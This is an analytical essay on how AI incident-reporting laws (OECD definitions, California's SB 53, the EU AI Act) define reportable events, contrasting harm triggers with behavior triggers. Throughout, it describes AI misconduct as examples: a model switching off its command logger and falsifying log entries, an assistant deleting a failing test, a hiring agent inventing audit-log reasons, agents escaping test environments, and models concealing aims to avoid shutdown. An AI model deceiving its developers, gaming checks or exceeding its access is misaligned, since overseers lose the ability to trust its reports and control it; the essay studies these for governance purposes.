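# Harm-triggered and behavior-triggered definitions in AI incident reporting

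## What an AI incident definition does, and how the OECD separates incidents from hazards

AI incident reporting means collecting information about events in which an AI system caused harm or might have caused it. Aviation and nuclear power have long recorded their own failures. The researcher Sean McGregor had those industries in mind when he began work on the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, in late 2018, as he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable AI models, now require some developers to report certain serious events to an authority, and New York has adopted California's definition.

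How much a regulator learns from such a law depends on how the law defines the event to be reported. Sources use the word "incident" differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, apply it to events that "did or could have caused harm". The glossary of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) limits it to events with actual consequences, such as physical injury or property loss. A self-driving car stopping a metre short of a pedestrian would be an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the glossary's.

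### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has five parts: a party that must report, an authority that receives the report, an event that starts the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. In California the party is a frontier developer, a company that has trained a model above the statute's compute threshold. The authority is normally the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the event is a "critical safety incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. EU deadlines for high-risk systems vary with the harm, from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for most other cases, so in the EU the wording of the definition also determines the deadline.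 If a duty has no penalty and no inspector who can ask for records, compliance is voluntary in practice.

Most of the difficulty in drafting a definition is in specifying the event. A harm trigger requires a company to report only when a listed harm has occurred. A behavior trigger depends on what the model did, whether or not harm followed. A capability trigger requires no event, so the company must notify the authority because of what a model can do or how much computing power was used to train it.

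Suppose a company leaves a new model tidying up old code overnight on the company's servers. The model switches off the program that records its commands and writes false entries so that the log looks complete. An engineer notices the next morning. No data has gone missing and no customer finds out. The company would have to report this under a behavior trigger that covers deception of the developer, but not under a harm trigger. A capability trigger would have required notice weeks earlier, when the model crossed the compute threshold or a test showed that it could evade monitoring, regardless of how the model later behaved.

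A harm trigger would also catch some events that a behavior trigger would miss. For example, a fraudster might ask a model for a persuasive letter and use it to take a pensioner's savings. A behavior trigger would miss this because the model did what its user asked and did not deceive anyone supervising it.

The terms "misaligned behavior" and "near miss" also have different meanings. Misaligned behavior occurs when a model pursues something its developer or user did not intend and would not approve of. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, and the assistant deletes the test. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a hospital's dosing software recommends ten times the right dose and a pharmacist catches the error. This near miss does not involve misaligned behavior, because the software made an error but was not pursuing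 anything. Misaligned behavior also need not be a near miss, since deleting a test in a hobby project endangers no one.

The distinction helps reconcile two statements about current law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gomez and colleagues that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act contains a duty to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that SB 53 does cover one kind of event before any harm occurs: a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Both can be right, because California's law singles out a type of conduct and doesn't cover an ordinary error that a human catches in time.

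### Trigger type and severity threshold are separate choices

A drafter must also decide how grave a harm or risk has to be before the duty applies. This is the severity threshold, and it combines freely with either kind of event trigger:

| | Low severity threshold | High severity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm trigger** | Any injury or financial loss that an AI system causes | A death, or the lasting failure of a power grid |
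| **Behavior trigger** | Any attempt by a model to mislead its developer | An attempt to mislead the developer that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe |

The objection that behavior triggers would overwhelm an authority with trivial reports applies to those with a low threshold (the lower left cell). SB 53's deception clause has a high threshold (the lower right cell), since the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Drafters can reduce the number of reports by raising the threshold, without changing the trigger type. But if they want to hear about events before anyone is hurt, they need a behavior trigger, because lowering the threshold of a harm trigger only adds reports of smaller harms.

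The two rows differ in how the company would apply a severity threshold. It can count the injured or add up the losses after a harm, but when the conduct caused no harm, it has to estimate what might have followed.

### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, produced the most widely adopted terms for AI incidents. It compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments before setting out its definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The definitions start from the distinction between actual and potential harm.

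An AI incident, in their definition, is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system, or several together, "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, whether through the way people developed it, the way they used it, or a malfunction. A serious AI incident has the same structure and a graver list:

| What suffers | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | Injury or harm to health | Death, or serious harm to health |
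| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | A human rights violation, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or a serious breach |
| Property, communities, the environment | Harm | Serious harm |

The list of harms for an ordinary incident is broad. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. Misuse also counts, whether intentional or not. The system does not have to be on the market. Training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright, for example, which would make the training run an incident. An event inside a laboratory can therefore qualify if somebody suffers one of the listed harms. Perset and Aranda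 leave each jurisdiction to decide what makes an incident serious, but they add that an accumulation of small incidents could amount to a serious one.

The OECD's definition of an AI hazard differs from its definition of an AI incident by one phrase. An incident has led to harm, whereas a hazard "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and the four kinds of harm stay the same. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or to an AI disaster, the OECD's term for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

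### What "could plausibly lead to" adds

The phrase covers near misses, which Perset and Aranda explicitly classify as hazards, and conditions that have not yet produced any event. A hazard may be a "circumstance", and they give as examples elements of a system's design, training and operating context, at any stage of its life.

It also changes the kind of judgment a reporter has to make. Deciding whether an incident occurred requires judging past events, even if the causal link to the AI system is sometimes hard to establish, while deciding whether a hazard exists is partly a forecast. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of probability and severity, but they set no minimum probability or time limit for "plausibly", so two careful engineers can read the definition correctly and still disagree about whether the same facts amount to a hazard.

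The model that falsified its log caused no listed harm, so there was no incident. One engineer might call it a hazard because a model that can hide its actions from its monitors could go on to destroy a customer's data. Another might disagree because this model had access to nothing of value and too many further steps lie between a falsified log and any listed harm. A behavior trigger would avoid this disagreement because the model's deception of its developer would be enough to meet the definition.

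The OECD defines a hazard by the harm that might follow, so a hazard is not a behavior trigger. A missing safeguard can qualify even if no model has done anything, and deception by a model may not count if no listed harm looks plausible.

The definition would also need to be narrower to trigger a legal duty. Perset and Aranda include AI-related risks that could lead to incidents, and almost any capable model carries some risk of that kind. A standing risk also often has no clear date from which a 15-day deadline could run.

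### How the 2025 reporting framework treats hazards

In 2025 the OECD used its definitions to design a reporting form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Submitting a report is voluntary, but every report must include the seven mandatory criteria: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and harm type.

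Hazards have no separate form. They are options under severity, where the choices are, in order, hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Using one format for every record is convenient for a database, but it combines whether harm happened and how serious it was or would have been in a single answer. Anyone who reads the options as a ranking from least to most serious will place a model that nearly cut off a city's electricity below one that cost a customer twenty euros.

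The compulsory harm-type field causes a similar difficulty. A submitter reporting the falsified log would have to choose a type such as physical, psychological or economic harm, though none occurred, or tick "other" and explain. Optional fields cover the system's level of autonomy and any link between the incident and the AI model, but no field covers whether the model deceived anyone or acted against its instructions. A submitter can put that in the free-text description, where it is harder to search for and count.

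### Near harm in the AI Incident Database

The editors of the AI Incident Database define an AI incident differently, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. The word "alleged" lowers the standard of evidence, since the editors record public allegations and do not adjudicate every factual claim. The phrase "near harm" means that the definition also covers near misses.

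The AI Incident Database's editors keep a separate category, "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. In one of their worked examples, they class a news story about slight changes to street signs that fool machine-learning systems as an issue, because no one has exploited the vulnerability yet. In their slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), they explain their choice of the word "incident": "accident" and "malfunction" would leave out intended harms, and "hazard" was "not event-y".

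The pharmacist's catch is an incident in the AI Incident Database, and the altered street sign is an issue. Both are hazards under the OECD's definition, which covers near misses as well as flaws that nobody has yet exploited. An early classification of 100 entries in the database suggests that public sources often do not reveal whether an event caused harm. Of those entries, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear or unknown.

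### A shared vocabulary with no duty to report

The OECD supplies only one of the five parts of a reporting duty, a description of the event, along with a form for recording it. It does not specify who must report, a deadline or a penalty. *Name it to tame it* explains that the OECD left these out so that regulators in different countries can work from the same reference points while each decides which incidents and hazards to address. Perset and colleagues intend their framework to complement national reporting rules.

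A company therefore cannot determine its obligations from the OECD's terms, even where a statute uses similar ones. Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a serious AI incident with the one then before the European Parliament, but the OECD's list includes serious harm to communities and the EU's does not. McGregor reports that H.R. 9333, a US bill introduced in June 2026, would define a range of incident terms, including hazards and failure modes, and create a path to federal reporting. He expects the terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

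The OECD itself uses its definitions to run its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor takes events from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, when the articles about an event point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. The way journalists describe an event can therefore change its label from incident to hazard. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit reports directly.

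A monitor built on news reports covers only events that reach the news. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page states that many incidents never become public and that those in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset. Other channels add little information about near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, and the World Internet Conference judged that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing.

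The blind spot is largest inside laboratories. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in the developers' cases gained unauthorized access to external systems, so outsiders might have noticed. The model that falsified its log touched nothing beyond its developer's own servers, so a news monitor would learn what it did only if the company published an account or an employee talked.

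## Whether a harm trigger would first register misalignment at a catastrophe

The falsified log is one event that a harm trigger would miss. That might not matter much if other episodes of misaligned behavior soon did enough damage to require a report. There is an argument that they might not, and that the first misaligned act an authority hears about could be a disaster:

1. Misaligned behavior usually does no harm at first.
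2. Under a harm trigger, a company has nothing to report until a listed harm occurs.
3. A capable model that conceals its aims may avoid causing small harms, because small harms invite investigation.
4. Therefore, the first event in the authority's records may be a very large one.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves 50 times and each episode has a 1% chance of causing a harm that the law lists. If the episodes are independent, the chance that none leads to a report is about 61% (0.99^50). The authority would probably have heard nothing, and it couldn't tell 50 harmless episodes from no episodes.

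The general formula is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of reportable harm in each episode and n is the number of episodes. The answer depends heavily on p:

| Chance of reportable harm per episode | No report after 50 episodes | No report after 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 8% | Practically zero |

At a harm rate of 1%, a report becomes more likely than not only at the 69th episode.

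The same formula works for a behavior trigger if p is the chance that the developer notices an episode of misbehavior. If engineers catch one episode in twenty, the chance of having no reports after 50 episodes is 8%. So a behavior trigger that covers the conduct gives earlier warning whenever an episode is more likely to be noticed by the developer than to cause reportable harm.

### What concealment changes

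The formula assumes that whether one episode is harmful is independent of whether the next one is. This assumption fails if a model is hiding its aims, because whatever kept it from causing harm the first time will probably keep it from causing harm the next time.

Suppose a misbehaving model is equally likely to be one of two kinds. A concealing model never causes a small harm, and a careless one causes reportable harm in 2% of episodes, so the average is still 1%. The chance of no report after 50 episodes is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98^50, or about 0.68, which is only slightly worse than before. After 500 episodes it is still 0.50, compared with 0.007 when the episodes were independent. An official who knew about all 500 episodes should infer from the lack of reports that the model is almost certainly concealing, but one who sees only the empty record may take it as a good sign.

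Even after a long period without reports, the first report is likely to be of a catastrophe only if small harms are missing from the record. Suppose misaligned models would cause 99 small harms for every catastrophic one. With no concealment, the first harm on record has a 1% chance of being catastrophic. If the models conceal their misalignment by avoiding 90% of the small harms, the chance is 1 ÷ (9.9 + 1), or about 9%. It reaches 50% only when they avoid 99% of them. The argument therefore holds only if concealment is nearly complete.

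### How well the premises hold

Some evidence suggests that misaligned behavior is usually harmless at first. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. But a test environment limits the damage a model can do, and the share of harmful episodes could rise as companies give agents access to real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

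The premise about harm triggers is true by definition, but current laws don't rely on harm alone. Arnold and Llerena note that only one of the four categories of critical safety incident, the deception clause, does not require actual harm. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that the EU has one category of serious incident without a harm threshold, the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. They add that a developer would struggle to identify such an infringement from monitoring data. Arnold and Llerena argue that when a law requires reports only after mass harm, the government learns little from them that it would not have learned anyway.

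The premise about concealment is the weakest. It rests on the idea that a model has a reason to avoid discovery, whatever it is pursuing, if it expects its developer to retrain it or shut it down afterward. To act on that reason, the model would have to predict which harms people will trace back to it and consistently avoid causing them over a great many tasks. METR described much of the cheating it saw as "flagrant", which is inconsistent with careful concealment. But the episodes people discover are mostly those in which the model did not try to hide or hid badly, so they provide little evidence of how common successful concealment is.

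Concealment is also a problem for behavior triggers. If a model conceals its behavior perfectly, its developer has nothing to report under either rule. Detection is imperfect even without concealment. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A behavior trigger is most useful for models that try to deceive their developers and sometimes get caught.

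### The 2026 paper on escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues studied when an AI incident in one country should lead to an international response. They reviewed SB 53, the EU AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and incident rules from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. They derived eight criteria from 27 candidate dimensions and arranged the criteria in a flowchart. The assessor asks whether AI was a cause, whether the system is in scope, whether one of three emergencies has occurred, and whether the incident is part of a pattern. The other four criteria cover the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, irreversible consequences abroad, and near misses. The outcome is escalation, a lesser alert, or no action.

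The three emergencies lead to escalation without any confirmed harm:

- A model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that let whoever holds them run it), and nobody has confirmed containment.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.

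Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart, along with variants in which they changed details such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no action.

The alert closest to misaligned behavior involved a coding agent using the name MJ Rathbun. In February 2026 the agent researched a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, then published a blog post accusing the maintainer of bias. Gomez and colleagues scored the harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, below the threshold of 4. The incident did not meet the criteria for spread or irreversible consequences abroad either, and the flowchart would have discarded it if it had not qualified as a near miss.

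Gomez and colleagues find that rules requiring confirmed harm can delay a report until severe and irreversible harm has spread. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it can't see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado summarize the paper in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* and add that the chance to intervene may have passed by the time harm is confirmed. Gomez and colleagues apply the criticism to both the EU AI Act and SB 53, with the deception clause as a partial exception.

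Gomez and colleagues' account of SB 53 needs a small correction before anyone uses it to check a reporting duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put the reporting duty in a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code and whistleblower protections in a new chapter of the Labor Code. Gomez and colleagues cite the Labor Code definition. Their summary of it counts theft of model weights that results in property damage, whereas the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote requires death or bodily injury.

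The stress tests provide limited support for the finding about timing. None of the ten incidents met any of the three emergency conditions as it actually happened. Only a hypothetical variant in which an AI system had helped with an alleged plot to use the poison ricin did. The finding therefore rests on a reading of the laws and on reasoning about who can observe what. This basis seems sound to me, but it does not include a documented case of a harm trigger failing. The paper's real-world illustration is a school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account before the shooting but allegedly did not alert the police. That case concerns a person's violence rather than a model's conduct, and it was excluded under the flowchart because AI was not a cause. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents is a small sample and that other assessors might score them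 differently.

They give three conditions that together justify escalating before harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. On the first condition, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

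The falsified log would probably fail this test because severe harm was not likely, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have to report it. Escalation mobilizes several governments, while a report may take an engineer an afternoon, so a lower bar for reporting is reasonable. Still, a drafter who wants a broad behavior trigger will need a justification beyond these three conditions.

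### Less capable systems may cause small harms first

One objection is that there are many AI systems and most will not be skilled at hiding, so careless ones will cause small harms long before a careful one causes a large harm. If each of 500 independent episodes across the industry has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. The blog post about the maintainer and the Hugging Face breach are consistent with this, since each harmed an outsider without causing a catastrophe.

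I think this objection defeats the literal version of the argument, because the first sign of misalignment anywhere is unlikely to be a catastrophe. But a report about a careless system is mostly evidence about that system, and an authority cannot learn from it whether a more capable model at another company is concealing something. Developers also fix the failures that cause visible trouble. If a fix teaches a model to avoid getting caught rather than to stop misbehaving, later versions will have a cleaner record without being safer.

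Small harms can also go unreported because nobody knows which model caused them. In the maintainer's case, nobody ever identified the agent's operator or its underlying model, so no developer could have known that it had something to report. The part of the argument that still holds is that a harm trigger gives the latest warning about the models that are best at hiding their misalignment.

### A lower severity threshold might be enough

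Another objection is that the severity threshold causes the problem, not the harm trigger. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A law that used only this threshold would leave all 99 small harms out of the record, even if the model hid nothing. The remedy would be to keep the harm trigger and lower the threshold, which would not require anyone to decide whether a model had deceived people. If the lower threshold raised the chance of reportable harm from 0.1% to 5% per episode, the chance of no report after 50 episodes would drop from 95% to 8%.

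This is right for careless systems, so harm triggers shouldn't be blamed for everything that high thresholds exclude. But a lower threshold only adds smaller harms, so the definition would still exclude the falsified log and stolen weights that the thief had not yet used. A low threshold would also bring in many harms unrelated to misalignment, like the fraud against the pensioner.

### Events may come out anyway

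Authorities can also learn about events from victims, employees and the companies themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach five days before OpenAI described its own role, although Arnold and Llerena conclude that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the statute extends California's existing protections for whistleblowing employees. If these channels work, a narrow reporting duty may do little damage.

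Victims, however, can only report what has harmed them, so, like a harm trigger, they miss misalignment that has not harmed anyone. Employees can report some of these cases, but only if they know about them and are willing to take a personal risk. LawAI describes the whistleblower provisions as a way to enforce the statute's transparency requirements, which suggests that the provisions will be weaker where there is no requirement to enforce.

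Companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, as Arnold and Llerena point out, and The Future Society (2026) says effective incentives for disclosure are difficult to create. A company can also choose what to leave out. OpenAI's summary of the breach left unclear how hard the test environment was to escape and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. A legal duty to disclose would not necessarily fill those gaps, because existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

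## Deciding whether an event is reportable under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, report to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A provider is normally the company that developed the system.

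Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four listed harms. A provider can test an event with five questions:

1. Is the system a high-risk AI system on the EU market?
2. Was there an incident or malfunction?
3. Has one of the four harms occurred?
4. Did the incident or malfunction cause the harm, or is it reasonably likely that it did?
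5. Which deadline applies?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, Article 73 does not require a report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, gives the most detailed account of how to answer them, but it does not bind the courts. The duty to report probably binds nobody before December 2027, because of an amendment the EU adopted in July 2026.

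### High-risk systems on the EU market

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its provider may intend it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy (Annex I). Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

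According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification, a system stays high-risk even if a human approves every decision, and several agents that work together toward a high-risk purpose count as one system. A company can also become a provider without meaning to, for example by creating an agent to sift CVs (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). If the company uses the agent only on its own applicants, it may have an argument against reporting, because Article 73(1) mentions only systems "placed on the Union market", while Article 73(9) adds systems "put into service".

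The case of the model that falsified its log while tidying code is excluded at this first question, because the model was working on its developer's own servers and maintaining code is not an Annex III use. The developer therefore does not have to consider what the model did.

Other high-risk systems are wholly or partly exempt from Article 73 because different EU laws already require reports about them. Cars and aircraft are fully exempt, and the 2026 amendment exempted machinery too. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. If the hospital's dosing software is a medical device and an overdose kills a patient, the software's provider reports the death under medical device law, not the AI Act.

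Article 73(9) sets the same limit for Annex III systems whose providers are subject to equivalent reporting duties. In its draft, the European Commission applies this limit to whole sectors, including electricity, water and digital infrastructure. The Act's category for disrupted infrastructure would then cover very little. This reading seems too broad, because the article refers to providers who are themselves subject to the other laws, and a software firm that sells a load-balancing tool to a grid operator may not be. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission describes a provider that learns of an outage from its customer's report and must then treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act.

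### What counts as an incident or malfunction

The Act does not define "incident". The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance specified in the technical documentation. Its examples are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

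Almost any misaligned behavior would meet this description, so the second question filters out little. It does exclude some harms that users cause themselves, such as when a recruiter receives a fair shortlist from the system and crosses off the women. The Commission limits the duty to report to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

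An event that passes only this question is an ordinary incident, and the Act has no duty to report those.

### The four harms

The enacted text lists the harms in points (a) to (d), and the Commission's draft explains how it would read each one:

| Point | Enacted words | Reading in the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Includes a condition that needs hospital treatment and a temporary impairment of a bodily function |
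| (b) | "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | The disruption must be both serious and irreversible, for example because someone has to rebuild a facility or cannot restore essential records |
| (c) | "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Only a significant interference with rights on a large scale |
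| (d) | "serious harm to property or the environment" | Property counts if it can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price |

The list does not include financial loss, and the Commission, unlike the OECD, discusses property in terms of damage, repair and replacement. Money that a person loses through a bad automated decision would therefore probably have to fall under point (c) to be reportable.

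### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

The Commission reads these words as a but-for test. The incident caused the harm if, without the incident, the harm would probably not have occurred in the form it did.

The word "indirectly" covers cases where someone acts on the system's output. In one of the Commission's examples, software misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the software's reading, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the rest. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting by pointing out that a human made the final decision.

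The draft also illustrates indirect causation with a scoring system that wrongly marks one person as unreliable, after which a lender refuses them a loan. The provider must report the refusal only if it is also one of the four harms, and under the Commission's reading of point (c), a single refusal is too small to count.

Article 73(2) requires the provider to report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it does not need proof of causation. The quoted phrase concerns uncertainty about the cause of a harm that has already happened, though it is easy to misread as covering harm that is likely to happen.

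### Deadlines

A provider must report immediately once it has established the link or its reasonable likelihood. The Act also sets outer limits:

| Event | Latest report after someone becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states | 2 days |
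| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the 15 days for reporting an incident run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organization that uses the system) becomes aware of it. The provider's deadline can therefore depend on when its customer learned of the incident. The Commission's draft guidance mentions only the provider when it sets out the deadlines, so a company that relied on it could report late. The draft does tell deployers to inform the provider within 24 hours, and to take over the provider's duties if the provider doesn't answer within another 24.

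If the facts are still unclear, the provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before telling the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

### Why near misses fall outside

Article 3(49) only covers an event that "leads to" harm, so it leaves out what the OECD calls hazards, however severe the harm could have been. If an AI system that controls a lift's brakes lets the cabin fall twenty floors before a mechanical backup stops it, and nobody is hurt, Article 73 does not require a report. If a much smaller jolt breaks a passenger's wrist, the provider probably has to report it, because a temporary impairment of the body counts as serious harm to health.

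The EU legislature has explicitly covered near misses in other laws. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires reports of an incident that "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption". In explaining how these reports relate to the AI Act, the European Commission includes only those about disruption that has already occurred. A water company may therefore have to report a near miss under NIS2 even though the AI Act does not require it.

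The Commission considers a "widespread infringement" reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so the term shortens the deadline but adds no new reportable event. On a broader reading, which the Commission rejects, a breach that is only likely to cause harm could be reportable, because the term's definition includes breaches "likely to harm" people's collective interests and Article 73(3) lists it beside serious incidents with an "or" between them.

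The law's purpose doesn't make near misses reportable, because the definition expressly requires harm. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement of the draft gives early detection of risks as one of its aims, and near misses are an obvious source of early warnings. But a report of actual harm can also be early, as when one passenger's broken wrist alerts the authority before a hundred more lifts fail. Schwab and colleagues also relay a finding by Gomez and colleagues that the Act has no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each below the threshold, so twenty harmless falls are no more reportable than one.

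The Commission treats surgery to prevent a life-threatening or impairing injury as serious harm, so a passenger who needed such an operation would count as seriously harmed even after a full recovery.

A provider may also have to tell the authorities about a near miss under Article 20, which applies when the provider learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A lift with failing brakes could well meet that condition. The duty concerns dangerous products and has no 15-day deadline. The 2026 amendment postponed it along with the other obligations for high-risk systems.

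### The partial opening for fundamental rights

Point (c) does not require physical injury or financial loss, and it is the only one of the four points without the word "serious" or a reference to death.

The Commission's draft would add a threshold by making an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. The Commission argues that Article 73 covers only serious incidents and that, without the threshold, authorities would receive reports that need no action.

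The practical concern is reasonable, but the textual argument is weak. "Serious incident" is a defined term, and the definition already states what makes an incident serious. A court could apply point (c) as written and reject the condition of scale. The draft also gives no number for "large scale", so a provider with 40 affected applicants would have to guess whether the incident qualifies.

Misaligned behavior is most likely to be reportable when the behavior is itself the infringement. Suppose an employer tells an agent to read only CVs, and the agent searches for the medical histories of 10,000 applicants. The employer has rejected nobody, and no applicant knows about the search. But data protection law restricts the processing of health data regardless of what anyone later does with it, so the provider may have to report. The Commission gives a related example in which a tool infers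 hereditary conditions from pharmacy purchases without consent, although the people affected in that example also paid higher premiums.

This is the closest Article 73 comes to a behavior trigger. It still depends on a breach of the law, not on whether the model acted against instructions, so the infringement would be the same if the employer had ordered the search.

### Could deception qualify?

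Deceiving a user can cause a listed harm. For example, a system that assesses benefit claims might tell claimants it has considered their medical letters when it has not. If a public agency relies on the assessments and refuses thousands of disabled people, the refusals could amount to large-scale discrimination. If so, the provider would have to report because of the refusals. A false message to one claimant whose benefits continue would be an incident, but not a reportable one.

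Deception of a developer is harder to fit into the definition. The best argument for including it starts from the Act's requirement that high-risk systems keep automatic logs. One purpose of the Act is to protect fundamental rights, and logs help people discover violations. On this argument, when an agent falsifies its log, an obligation "intended to protect fundamental rights" has not been met, so point (c) applies even if no applicant or customer has been harmed.

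This argument has three problems. First, the provider is obliged to build a system with adequate logging, and a provider that did so has not clearly breached that obligation if the agent later writes false entries. Second, if a bad log were enough, every serious logging fault would be a serious incident, including one caused by a full disk, and points (a), (b) and (d) would hardly matter for systems that keep logs. Third, the Commission looks for significant interference with people's rights on a large scale, and a developer who reads a false log has not lost a right under the Charter.

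The first problem is disputable because a provider could be at fault for giving an agent write access to its own audit log. The other two alone make the argument a poor basis for a reporting decision. Deceiving a developer is almost certainly not reportable under Article 73 unless a listed harm follows.

### A hiring agent caught early and caught late

Suppose an Irish vendor builds a hiring agent on a language model licensed from another company and starts selling it in January 2028. A retailer in Spain uses the agent to score applicants. The agent is supposed to read every CV and record the reasons for each score in an audit log. It begins to skip CVs with foreign diplomas, which take longer to check. It gives these CVs low scores and writes invented reasons in the log.

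In the first version, one of the vendor's engineers compares the log with the record of opened files and finds the mismatch before the retailer has seen any scores. The system is high-risk because hiring is an Annex III use, and the agent did not work as intended. But nobody has lost a job opportunity, so the answer to the third question is no. The vendor can correct the scores and has nothing to report under Article 73, even though the agent lied to the people supervising it and would have kept doing so.

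In the second version, the retailer has already rejected 300 qualified applicants, most of them of foreign origin, when a manager notices the pattern on Monday 6 March 2028. The first two answers are the same as before. The third is now probably yes, because excluding candidates by ethnicity is one of the Commission's examples of a reportable infringement, though the vendor might dispute whether diplomas stand in for ethnicity or whether 300 people is a large scale. Causation is straightforward, because the retailer considered only applicants the agent scored highly, and qualified people would have been among them if the agent had read their CVs.

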